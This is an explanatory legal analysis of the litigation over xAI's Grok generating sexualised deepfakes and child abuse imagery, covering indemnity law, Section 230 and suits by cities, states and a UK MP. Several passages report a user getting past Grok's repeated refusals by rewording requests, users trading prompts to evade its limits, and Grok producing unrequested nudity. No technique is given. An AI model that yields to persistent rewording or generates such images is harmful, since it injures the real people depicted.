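If a victim did sue xAI, *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987) would make it harder for xAI to pass the bill to the user. A Daniel employee had sued Ethyl over an injury, and Ethyl wanted Daniel to pay under their contract. The Texas Supreme Court refused because a contract must specifically state that it covers a company's own negligence. The same rule applies when both parties are at fault, so Ethyl couldn't recover even for Daniel's part in the accident.

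Neither version of xAI's clause mentions xAI's negligence, and "any and all claims" is too general to pass the test. Two 1994 decisions extend the test beyond damages for negligence. *Houston Lighting & Power v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* requires equally specific wording for strict liability, which would cover the strict liability form of the design defect claim. *Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates* applies the test to the cost of defending a negligence claim, whether or not the company seeking indemnity was negligent.

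xAI would presumably say that it wants cover for Harwood's deliberate acts and not for its own carelessness. That would be a good answer to a claim that blamed xAI for nothing except what Harwood did. But victims have little reason to bring such a claim. The women and the teenagers all accuse xAI of its own failures, and under *Fisk* a court looks at what the plaintiff alleges.

The drafting is easy to fix. In *Atlantic Richfield v. Petroleum Personnel* (1989), the Texas Supreme Court accepted a clause that expressly included the protected company's negligent acts. But xAI left its clause unchanged in October, three months after suing Harwood. Perhaps its lawyers think the existing text is good enough, or perhaps the company didn't want to publish terms asking teenagers and their parents to pay for its negligence.

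The wording must also be conspicuous, which under *Dresser Industries v. Page Petroleum* (1993) means that a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. xAI calls the clause "clear and conspicuous" in its complaint. The clause has its own heading, which helps, but it is in ordinary type between a warranty disclaimer and a limit on xAI's liability, both largely in capitals.

A user also has to find the terms to notice the indemnity clause. In August, *Skaggs* held that Grok's screens didn't bind one user to those terms. PPC Land explains that the ruling applied California contract law, so O'Connor could reach a different result. Still, Texas law requires the clause to stand out, and it may have trouble meeting that requirement when the terms are behind a link that another judge thought users would miss.

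*Dresser* makes an exception for someone who actually knew about the clause. Grok's alleged refusals might show that Harwood knew the content rules, but not that he knew he had promised to pay xAI's lawyers.

### Deliberate and statutory wrongs

Better drafting might not help xAI with claims under Masha's Law, because a victim has to prove that the company committed a federal crime, and courts are reluctant to enforce contracts that relieve people of the consequences of deliberate wrongdoing. In *Zachry Construction v. Port of Houston Authority* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to let the port use a contract term to escape liability for deliberately and wrongfully interfering with a builder's work.

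xAI could distinguish that case, since an indemnity doesn't stop the injured person from being paid. *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969) is closer. There, a federal appeals court in New York denied indemnity to an underwriter that knew a document for investors was misleading. The underwriter had a contract promising to cover it, but the court thought reimbursement would weaken its incentive to obey securities law. The same reasoning fits a statute meant to deter the production of CSAM, although Masha's Law itself doesn't mention indemnity.

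xAI should owe the fixed sum only if it knew enough to violate the criminal statutes, and that knowledge is a strong reason not to make the user reimburse it. Otherwise, it has only its defence costs to recover. xAI could argue that its knowledge was general and technical, while the user chose a particular child and deliberately made the image. A judge might find that comparison persuasive as a matter of fairness, but I think relying on it would be risky for a company that had just lost a case about CSAM.

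### Fairness to a consumer

Texas courts can refuse to enforce a term that was grossly one-sided when the parties made the contract, though they seldom do. A user could argue that xAI's published terms are this one-sided, because they cap what xAI can owe a user at the greater of $100 and what the user has paid, but don't cap what the user can owe xAI. Someone who has never paid for Grok could therefore recover at most $100 from the company while promising to cover a judgment of any size against it.

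xAI also exempts consumers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland from the indemnity clause altogether. It can evidently offer Grok without one, which makes it harder to defend the clause as a commercial necessity.

In xAI's favour, such clauses are common. *User Indemnification Obligation To xAI*, an automated analysis by ConductAtlas, counts them on 225 of the 343 platforms ConductAtlas tracks. Using Grok is optional, and a user who follows the rules is much less likely to cause a lawsuit. Harwood would also be an unsympathetic person to raise the objection if xAI proves its allegations about him. A court could avoid the question by deciding the case on *Ethyl*, which applies whether or not the user is sympathetic.

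### A worked example

Suppose one user alters childhood photographs of three people, who sue xAI under Masha's Law and each win the fixed $150,000. The court also awards them a combined $200,000 in legal fees, and xAI spends $300,000 on its own lawyers. The case costs xAI $950,000 in total.

If a court enforced the clause in full, the user would owe $650,000 under the duty to indemnify and the other $300,000 under the duty to defend. If the court applied *Ethyl* or *Globus*, the user would owe nothing under the clause. xAI might then have no other way to make the user share the cost, because Masha's Law doesn't give one wrongdoer a right to recover part of an award from another, and federal courts rarely create such a right themselves.

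If the user has $60,000 that creditors can reach, xAI would collect about 6% of its costs and bear the remaining $890,000, even if the clause were fully enforceable. Insurance is unlikely to make up the difference, since household policies usually exclude deliberate harm. The user could also file for bankruptcy, which can cancel many contract debts. xAI would then have to argue that its claim fell under an exception, such as the one for wilful and malicious injury.

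The three victims would still be entitled to their $650,000 from xAI. They never signed its terms, so the company can't make them pursue the user first or wait until it has collected from him. But the clause could hurt them if they also sued the user, because xAI would then compete with them for the same $60,000, with a larger claim than any of theirs.

### What a default judgment would settle

A commenter on Techdirt's article suggested that xAI hopes Harwood won't respond, because a default judgment would endorse its theory without anyone arguing the other side. There is no evidence of xAI's motive, but a default judgment could have that effect.

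A defendant who defaults doesn't concede the plaintiff's legal conclusions, as the federal appeals court for Texas held in *Nishimatsu Construction v. Houston National Bank* (1975). Harwood's silence could establish that he accepted the terms and broke them, but O'Connor should still decide for himself whether the clause covers xAI's own fault. However, some Texas courts treat the *Ethyl* rule as a defence that the party asked to pay has to raise, so O'Connor might never reach that question.

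If O'Connor declared the clause enforceable, the judgment would bind Harwood. If a victim later sued xAI, Harwood probably could no longer challenge the clause itself, but he could still dispute the amount and whether the clause covered a particular bill.

Other users could still contest the clause from the beginning after a ruling by default, because nobody would have litigated the point. The ruling would not bind other judges or the people in the pictures, and neither would the declaration xAI wants about its rules.

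### Users who have committed no crime

The published clause covers claims "related to" someone's use of Grok, even if the user committed no crime and broke none of xAI's rules. If a user asks for a satirical picture of a local politician, and the politician sues xAI for defamation and loses, then on a literal reading the user owes xAI the cost of defending the suit.

The October terms extend the risk to parents by making them responsible for all of a child's use of Grok. A parent who never typed a prompt could have to pay for a suit over a teenager's cruel picture of a classmate. The terms also make users responsible for what Grok does on their behalf, such as sending messages or dealing with a bank.

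*Ethyl* should protect most of these people when the underlying claim is that xAI was careless. But they would have to know about the rule and probably hire a lawyer to invoke it. A user with a house and savings might instead pay a few thousand dollars to settle after receiving a demand letter, and xAI would not have to defend the clause in court.

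## The dispute over calling Grok a neutral tool

xAI doesn't have to show that Grok is a "neutral tool" to win its contract claim against Harwood. The phrase is more useful in the suits against xAI, because judges have used "neutral tools" since 2008 to explain when Section 230 protects an online service from liability for what its users do. There is no evidence that xAI chose the words for that reason, though its lawyers presumably know the cases.

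### The critics

*xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, published on the French software developer site Developpez.com, accused xAI of posing as a mere supplier of a neutral tool to push legal responsibility onto an individual in any future dispute with victims. According to the headline, xAI wants the user to bear that responsibility alone. xAI hasn't quite asked for that, since the declaration it seeks would establish only that Harwood broke its rules, and its demand for indemnity assumes that victims could sue xAI and perhaps win.

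Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) asked whether the user or the developer is responsible for what an AI produces, and called the question crucial. But the article did little to criticize xAI, and its introduction scolded the user for supposedly thinking he could do anything with Grok and get away with it. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) similarly read the suit as xAI's attempt to show that making sexual deepfakes with Grok can land a user in court.

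The Next Web pointed out that xAI doesn't deny in its complaint that Grok can produce this material. xAI says that Grok refused and a determined user got past the refusals. The Next Web wrote that this argument "relocates responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard", and asked whether a company should release an image model if "a persistent amateur" can get such pictures from it. The question is fair, because rewording a request until it works takes patience but no technical skill.

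Mike Masnick of Techdirt has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do online, but he objected that xAI's complaint leaves out the company's own part in building and promoting the feature. He accepted that Harwood did something monstrous if the allegations are true. A reader replied that indemnity follows logically from Masnick's usual position, since it moves the cost to the user, and that Musk's promotion doesn't turn a user's content into the company's own speech.

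The reader has a point, and no plaintiff has to list its own faults in a complaint. But Masnick's usual view concerns services that carry what users write, and someone can consistently hold it while thinking that a company that makes the picture is in a different position.

### The best case for xAI

If xAI's allegations are true, Harwood had clear notice of the rules, used false names and kept rewording his requests after Grok refused them. xAI, as quoted by Deepfake Watch, calls this a "calculated scheme to weaponize" its product. Even Masnick acknowledges that police have arrested people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases because of xAI's own reports. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and no filter catches everything.

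A pharmacist who turns away several forged prescriptions and is fooled by the next is not usually to blame for what the forger does with the drugs. But a careful pharmacist would eventually stop serving that customer, so it matters how long xAI left Harwood's alleged accounts open.

xAI also has a good answer to the critics who say that Grok's refusals prove the company controls what it makes. Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated an online service as a publisher of its users' posts largely because it moderated them. That rule rewarded companies for not moderating at all. If having a filter made xAI liable for everything the filter missed, its safest course would be to have none.

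This answer works less well for an image generator than for a message board. Prodigy checked what other people had written, whereas Grok's second filter checks a picture Grok has just made. A court can hold xAI responsible for making the picture without punishing it for having a filter.

The bigger weakness of the neutral-tool argument is that few of the people suing xAI describe anything like Harwood's alleged persistence. The Reuters reporters got sexualised pictures of adults with plain requests, and the @grok account publicly posted millions of such pictures. Deepfake Watch calls Harwood an ideal test case because he is "impossible to root for". His case also suits xAI because the company says Grok repeatedly refused him, and it may not be able to show such refusals in the cases where it is the defendant.

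### Whether xAI can blame Harwood and still be liable

A court can hold both the user and the maker responsible. xAI told a federal appeals court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Rigorous protections can still fail, so xAI can say in one case that its safeguards were good and in another that somebody got around them without contradicting itself.

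xAI would contradict itself only if it argued that the user is the sole cause of an image. It alleges in Texas that Harwood "manipulated Grok to create CSAM", and on an ordinary reading of those words Harwood directed the process and Grok made the picture. For the argument under Section 230, xAI would probably need to say that the user created the content and Grok did not. The two statements are hard to combine, although a lawyer could try by comparing Grok to a camera or a paintbrush.

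Whether the enforcement figures help xAI depends on the claim. The Next Web said the reports to NCMEC show both that a filter works and how much it has to filter. In a negligence case, 73,604 reports could persuade a jury that xAI takes care, but they could also prove that the misuse was foreseeable, which plaintiffs have to show. The figures are less useful to victims suing under Masha's Law, because the reports don't show that xAI knew about a particular girl's picture.

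Reports from 2026 can't show what xAI knew when Grok was altering photographs in the last week of December. The 135,000 reports from 2025 are better evidence of that, though some may concern old images that users uploaded rather than images Grok made.

There is a decent argument for not using the reports against xAI at all, since a company that expects its reports to become evidence of guilt has a reason to look less carefully. Federal law partly addresses this by generally preventing people from suing a company for making such a report, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from citing the report to show what the company knew.

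Evidence rules give xAI somewhat more protection for its later improvements. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure that a company adopted after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. Jane Doe found her altered picture on 3 January, so she probably couldn't use the restrictions of 14 January to prove that Grok was defective. But she could use them to show that a safer design was possible if xAI disputed that.

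### Using the Texas complaint in California

The teenagers and the adult plaintiffs in California can offer xAI's complaint against Harwood as evidence, but factual statements in a complaint normally bind the party that made them only in that case. In the plaintiffs' cases, xAI could tell the jury that it relied on the criminal charges or has since learned more.

Judicial estoppel could restrict xAI further. The Supreme Court explained in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001) that a court can stop a party that won with one position from taking a clearly inconsistent one in a later case. Judges usually ask whether the first court accepted the earlier position. If O'Connor gave xAI a judgment on the basis that Grok made CSAM at Harwood's request, xAI would struggle to argue in California that Grok never makes it. Until there is such a judgment, the doctrine probably doesn't apply.

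xAI can't use the complaint in the same way for its own benefit. A company's statement that its product refused a request is not proof of the refusal when the company itself offers it. To prove that Grok refused Harwood, xAI would need its records of what he typed and how Grok responded. The plaintiffs in California could then ask for similar records about the users who allegedly altered their photographs, and xAI would find it difficult to say that it keeps none.

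Those records may matter more than any single sentence in the complaint. In the case of Jane Doe 4, whose stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images, they could show whether Grok refused many requests or hardly any.

### Where "neutral tools" comes from

The phrase became important in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Two fair housing groups said this was illegal discrimination. The company replied that the answers came from its users.

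The court refused to protect the questionnaire and the search system built on it. Under Section 230, a company is responsible for content it helped to create or develop, even in part. The judges worried that "develop" could cover almost anything a website does, so they limited it to "materially contributing" to whatever made the content allegedly unlawful. Roommates.com met that test because it had written the questions and required people to answer them.

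But the court protected the same website from liability for a box in which users could write whatever they liked, including discriminatory remarks, because the site had only supplied the box. The judges wrote that an ordinary search engine is also a neutral tool, even if somebody uses it to search for a "white roommate". In this sense, a tool is neutral if the company's contribution has nothing to do with what makes the result unlawful, regardless of whether the company is a good one or how many people misuse the tool.

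A company that loses the protection of Section 230 can still win its case. Roommates.com won four years after losing it, when the same appeals court decided that housing discrimination law didn't apply to the choice of a roommate.

### Applying the test to a model that makes the picture

An example in the *Roommates.com* opinion fits Grok well. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the protection of Section 230, but loses it by removing the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because that edit makes the message defamatory.

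Suppose a user uploads an existing non-consensual intimate image and asks Grok to brighten it. The edit has nothing to do with why the image is unlawful, so xAI would have a reasonable argument for protection against a civil claim. If the user instead uploads a lawful school photograph and asks Grok to undress the child, Grok's edit adds everything that makes the picture illegal.

xAI would answer that the user ordered the edit, whereas the imaginary editor acted alone. Grok handles a request to remove clothing with the same technology that it uses to remove a lamp post, so xAI could say that the user supplied the unlawful element and Grok supplied a general ability to change pictures. On that view, Grok is like the search engine.

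The closest precedent for xAI may be *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019). Fraudulent locksmiths had published false addresses, and Google's software turned those addresses into pins on a map. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Section 230 protected Google, even though its software had created the pins, because the information they presented came from the locksmiths. Section 230 also mentions software that can "translate" or "reorganize" content, and xAI could argue that Grok translates a written request into a picture.

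I doubt that this comparison would save xAI in most of the cases. 

The map pin only repeated a false address that was already in the locksmith's text, but Grok has to create the nude body because a school photograph doesn't contain one. Salvaggio quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says the output of such models is "new information" and that calling their makers mere publishers of other people's content is "disingenuous".

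Salvaggio also describes how companies shape outputs. They choose the training data, and some rewrite a user's request before the model receives it, without telling the user. If xAI's software rewrote a request in a way that made the picture more explicit, xAI would have contributed to what made the picture unlawful. But Salvaggio describes this rewriting as an industry practice, and plaintiffs would have to prove that it happened to the requests that produced their pictures.

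Some allegations against xAI would matter more than others under this test. The teenagers say xAI made explicit content "part of Grok's DNA", according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026). The survivor who sued in August alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive outputs. If she can prove it, the company helped produce the later images in a way that no user controlled.

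Musk's promotion of the feature, which is Masnick's main complaint, probably matters less here. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), another federal appeals court protected a gossip website that had selected its users' defamatory posts and added approving comments, because encouraging unlawful content did not by itself count as developing it. Promotion is better evidence in a negligence or design defect case, where it helps show what xAI could foresee.

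*Roommates.com* binds the judges in the California cases. A judge has ordered St. Clair's case moved to a Texas court, where *Roommates.com* isn't binding, although other appeals courts have adopted similar tests.

### Claims that Section 230 exempts

Several of the plaintiffs' claims resemble the exceptions in Section 230 without clearly falling within them. Courts have generally read the exception for federal criminal law as covering prosecutions and not civil suits. The teenagers therefore can't rely on it for their claims under Masha's Law, even though that law requires a victim to prove a federal crime.

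Another exception covers some civil trafficking claims. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the exception applies only if the website's own conduct broke the criminal trafficking law. The teenagers' fourth claim might qualify, but only if they prove what already looks like its hardest element.

A third exception covers intellectual property, and the right to control the use of one's likeness is arguably a form of it. The Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), but the Third Circuit allowed a newsreader to use it for a state-law claim in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). California is in the Ninth Circuit, so the adult plaintiffs there cannot use the exception for their state-law likeness claims and would have to rely on the argument that Grok made the pictures.

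### Design claims

Plaintiffs can also defeat a Section 230 defense by showing that their claim doesn't treat xAI as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They said many users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour, and one of the boys had opened the filter shortly before the crash. The Ninth Circuit let the suit continue because the parents accused Snap of designing a dangerous product, and Snap could have met its duty without changing or removing anything that users posted.

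The adult plaintiffs and the teenagers both say that xAI should have built a consent check or a better filter into Grok. xAI can reply that the boys died because of how the car was driven, whereas the injury here comes from the content of a picture. A duty to prevent certain pictures looks more like a duty to control content, and Section 230 usually protects companies from such a duty.

The Ninth Circuit drew a line of this kind in a 2025 case against X Corp., *Doe 1 v. Twitter*. Two boys sued because sexual videos of them stayed on the site after they complained. The court barred their claims about features that helped such material spread. It allowed their claims that the site's system for reporting CSAM was badly designed and that the company failed to report the videos promptly to NCMEC once it knew about them. The NCMEC ruling should help the teenagers, who also accuse xAI of failing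 to report.

Google and TikTok told a judge that the X Corp. decision confirmed that Section 230 bars a product claim that is really a disagreement about content moderation, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025). xAI could make the same argument about what users post on X. The argument fits pictures from Grok less well, because in both of those cases someone other than the company being sued had made the videos.

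The same distinction affects what St. Clair can claim. She alleges that the companies retaliated against her complaints by cutting off her income from X and generating many more images of her, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*. No user cut off her income, so the "neutral tool" argument doesn't apply to that allegation. But courts often protect a company's decisions about accounts. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a California federal court applied Section 230 to an account suspension even though X allegedly used AI to choose the account, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. St. Clair may therefore find it easier to sue over the images than over the lost income.

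### Whether a prompted image is the user's content

Justice Neil Gorsuch made the best-known judicial remark on generated content in February 2023, during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said AI could now generate poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so is not protected. His wording echoes the statute's list of what protected software may do.

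Gorsuch's remark did not settle the matter, though people often quote it as if it did. He immediately added "Let's assume that's right" and used the point to ask about something else. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. The remark shows how one justice was thinking in 2023, before any party had argued the question.

The legal scholar Jess Miers took the opposite view in a Techdirt article the following month. Miers argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that its output depends on the user's input and on material other people wrote. That makes it similar to a search engine, which also writes short summaries and completes people's queries. Miers also worried that without protection only the largest companies could afford the lawsuits, and that they would make their products refuse anything controversial.

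This argument is in one way stronger for sexual deepfakes than for the false statements that most scholars were then discussing. A user who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a sexual version has chosen both the victim and the wrong, whereas one who asks a chatbot an innocent question and receives a libel has contributed nothing unlawful. xAI would lose that advantage where Grok produced nudity that nobody had requested, as it reportedly did with Taylor Swift in August 2025.

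Even so, Miers's argument is hard to reconcile with the words "in part" in the statute. xAI may have helped create a picture even if the user did too. Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Their opinion doesn't bind courts, which interpret the text that Congress passed.

Baldocchi, writing for a Loyola Law School publication, states that Section 230 protects platforms that offer generative AI. This overstates the law, because the article cites the statute and a news report but no decision that applied the protection to a generated image. Salvaggio more accurately describes the law as unsettled, and *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) also presents the teenagers' case as a possible test of the statute.

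### What xAI has argued about free speech

xAI has gone to court over Grok's images with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. On 27 July, thirteen days after suing Harwood, it sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of identifiable people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists two legal theories, both under the First Amendment. One is that the law singles out speech because of its content. The other is that it forbids too much lawful speech along with the unlawful kind.

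Section 230 is not on that list, although it can override conflicting state laws. xAI's sister company, X Corp., had used it in the same state a year earlier. Its April 2025 challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). That suit concerned what people post on X, much of which Section 230 plainly covers. xAI's lawyers may have left Section 230 out of the later suit because they thought it was a weaker argument for pictures that Grok makes, or because they wanted to keep the case narrow.

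The Minnesota suit raises an awkward question for xAI about whose speech Grok's pictures are. If they are xAI's speech, the company has a direct interest in defending them but can hardly call Grok a neutral tool. If they are users' speech, xAI has to explain why it may sue on users' behalf. Minnesota argues that xAI can't sue for users and has no relevant free speech interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

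*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) shows what xAI risks by choosing the first answer. A ten-year-old girl died after attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that if a platform's choice of videos is its own expression under the First Amendment, that choice is also its own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. The girl's mother could therefore sue over the recommendation.

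Grok is an easier case for a plaintiff than TikTok, which had only selected someone else's video. But *Anderson* doesn't bind courts in California or Texas. The Ninth Circuit has treated recommendations as neutral tools, and in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) another appeals court protected Facebook's algorithm. A company can also have a free speech right to distribute other people's work, as a bookshop does, so xAI can rely on the First Amendment in Minnesota without automatically losing Section 230 protection elsewhere.

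The free speech argument is weakest for images of children. Federal appeals courts have repeatedly upheld penalties for sexual images made from photographs of real children, even when no abuse took place in front of a camera. xAI has a stronger argument for images of adults, for instance if a law also covers satire or art.

### What the courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida chatbot case, has so far come closest to the questions in the Grok suits. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot he had used heavily. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

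The adults suing xAI can argue that a missing consent check is like a missing age check. xAI can respond that their injury comes from what the picture expresses, which Conway distinguished from design flaws like a missing age check. Her decision gives little guidance on Section 230 because the defendant in that case didn't rely on the statute when it asked for dismissal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning in that case.

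Two courts have ruled on Minnesota's ban without resolving whether Grok's pictures are protected speech. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue. AI Challenge Watch notes that Frank didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the ban on hold while the case continues, MPR News reported. That order may mean the judges saw some merit in xAI's argument, but it is temporary.

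KQED reported that xAI had tried to move the class action Jane Doe began in January, pause it and identify its four plaintiffs, but did not mention Section 230. xAI could still raise that defence, since a defendant can normally do so in a later motion to dismiss or in its answer. By early December there was no public report that xAI had invoked Section 230 over an image Grok made, or that any court had decided whether the statute covers such images.

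## March to December 2026: claims by public authorities and a British MP, and new laws on AI image tools

Public authorities can avoid much of the argument over who created a picture by suing over what xAI told its customers. Baltimore filed such a suit on 24 March 2026. The city's lawyers called Baltimore the largest city to have sued xAI over deepfakes, according to Reuters' *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'* (2026). Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately commented.

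### Baltimore's suit

Baltimore's complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), makes a single claim under the city's Consumer Protection Ordinance, which takes its definitions from Maryland's consumer law. To prove deception, the city must show that the companies made a statement that could mislead consumers, or left out something important. It doesn't have to show that the statement misled or harmed anyone.

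A user's prompt does not affect whether xAI and X Corp. told the truth about their products. Similarly, a landlord who advertises a night guard but never hires one has deceived the tenants, whoever commits the burglary.

X Corp. claimed "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" in its published rules, which allowed only consensual nudity. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the policy could extend to computer-generated images. xAI's policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people. Baltimore alleges that the companies kept publishing these rules while Grok was making and posting pictures the rules prohibited.

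xAI can reply that a rule tells users what they may not do and doesn't guarantee that nobody will do it. Federal judges in California have taken both sides of this question. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let families sue an app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies and allegedly didn't. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it rejected a similar claim because a general statement about a safe environment was not a specific promise. Neither ruling binds Maryland's courts. "Zero tolerance" seems to fall somewhere between the two, although Baltimore can add that the company's own product was breaking the rule.

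Some of the city's evidence is weak. The city quotes a promise that Spicy Mode won't accept photographs of real people, but the promise appears on a site outside xAI's usual addresses, so the city will have to prove that xAI was behind it. It also treats the @grok account's post about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies, although Grok generates that account's replies. And it dates the estimated 3 million sexualised images to the eleven days after Musk's post of 31 December, but the count began two days before the post.

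Baltimore also argues that the companies' conduct was unfair even if they deceived nobody. A consumer can usually avoid a bad product by not buying it, but Grok can alter a photograph of someone who has never used it. This argument depends on how xAI designed Grok, so it partly raises the authorship dispute again. The city therefore calls Grok "the creator of these images". xAI would have more reason to raise Section 230 against this argument than against the claim about its statements.

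The city wants the maximum penalty for each violation, repayment of profits, restitution and an order to change the products. It estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have X accounts. Its own inputs give about 173,000, assuming people in Baltimore use X as much as other Americans. The number could greatly affect the total penalty if a judge counts one violation per consumer.

Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better when they use state consumer law than when they rely only on local statutes. Baltimore's ordinance uses the state's definitions, so the city can at least cite decisions about Maryland law.

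### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, sued xAI in the High Court in London on 3 June. She says users prompted Grok in January to make sexualised pictures and a violent video of her, and that other people then shared these on X and used them to make more. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She wants damages, a formal acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful, and an order that xAI comply with UK law.

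In a claim for misuse of private information, the court first asks whether the claimant could reasonably expect the information to stay private, and then weighs her privacy against the other side's freedom of expression. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that what matters is whether the information is private, not whether it is true. That would help Asato if xAI objected that a fake picture reveals nothing true about her body. The second stage should also favour her, because although politicians have to accept satire, a court is unlikely to put much value on a sexual deepfake.

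Asato may have more trouble showing that xAI itself misused her information. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers stole customers' details from a retailer, and the High Court threw out the misuse claim because the retailer had only failed to protect the information. xAI could argue that it too only failed to stop its users. Asato answers that Grok, unlike the hacked retailer, processed her photograph and generated the pictures.

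The data protection claim is probably the stronger of the two. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and altering it counts as processing. The main duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how the data is processed. xAI told Canada's privacy regulator that users have that role, but the regulator disagreed. A British judge doesn't have to follow the Canadian finding, but would face much the same facts. xAI decides how Grok edits a picture and reserves the right to reuse the result, so it is hard for the company to argue that it only follows users' instructions.

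British law also covers cases where more than one party is at fault. If xAI and a user were both controllers and both responsible, Asato could recover all her losses from xAI, which could then seek a contribution from the user. A person who processes data for purely private purposes is generally exempt, but a company that supplies the means to do so is not covered by that exemption. Once Asato proves a breach that harmed her, a controller can avoid paying only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, a demanding test for a company whose model made the picture.

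Stanciuc calls the case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates. English law has no equivalent of Section 230. It protects companies that host material supplied by users, but only until they know the material is unlawful. To use that protection, xAI would have to persuade the court that a user supplied Grok's output.

### The attorneys general

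In January, well before any American state sued xAI, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to warn the company. They accepted that "bad actors" were involved and that other AI services had similar problems, but argued that Grok "merits special attention" because of xAI's design choices, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

They demanded that xAI make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images, remove the existing ones, let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, and take action against users who had made illegal images. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* and the North Carolina Department of Justice summarise these demands. xAI arguably met the last one by suing Harwood in July, but the suit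 did not address the other three.

Two of the signatories, Oregon and Virginia, sued on 23 November. Oregon filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court against X Corp., SpaceX and the two companies formerly called xAI. Virginia filed a similar suit in Richmond. Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that both attorneys general, Dan Rayfield and Jay Jones, are Democrats and rely on their states' consumer protection laws.

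#### What the states allege

Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety, failing to disclose known risks, and "unconscionable" practices. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) quotes Rayfield accusing the companies of treating the lack of safeguards as "a feature, not a bug". Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product, and that the January paywall did not end the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable".

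Virginia's most useful evidence may be X's announcement on 14 January that it had put particular measures in place. A court can check whether those measures worked, while a rule against deepfakes is open to interpretation. The state points out that users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website. That doesn't necessarily make the announcement false, because X's main promise concerned the @grok account on X. The state would do better with evidence that @grok kept making sexualised edits of real people after the announcement. It could also cite the edit button, which still worked for free users the day after the announcement.

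Virginia also alleges that people openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to respond. If so, xAI could have found these methods by reading public posts, many of them perhaps on its own network. That would weaken its description of these users as unusually cunning.

Oregon cites a sharp rise in reports to NCMEC. According to Silverman, xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. xAI says it made only 73,604 reports between January and mid-July, so at least 146,630 of the January reports must have come from X Corp. Many of those may concern ordinary uploads unrelated to Grok. xAI also resubmitted old reports in January, which may have inflated the total.

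Oregon describes the quality of xAI's reports more carefully than the teenagers' lawyers do. It alleges that investigators could "initially" act on fewer than 13,500 of the 135,000 reports, and the word "initially" allows for xAI's later corrections.

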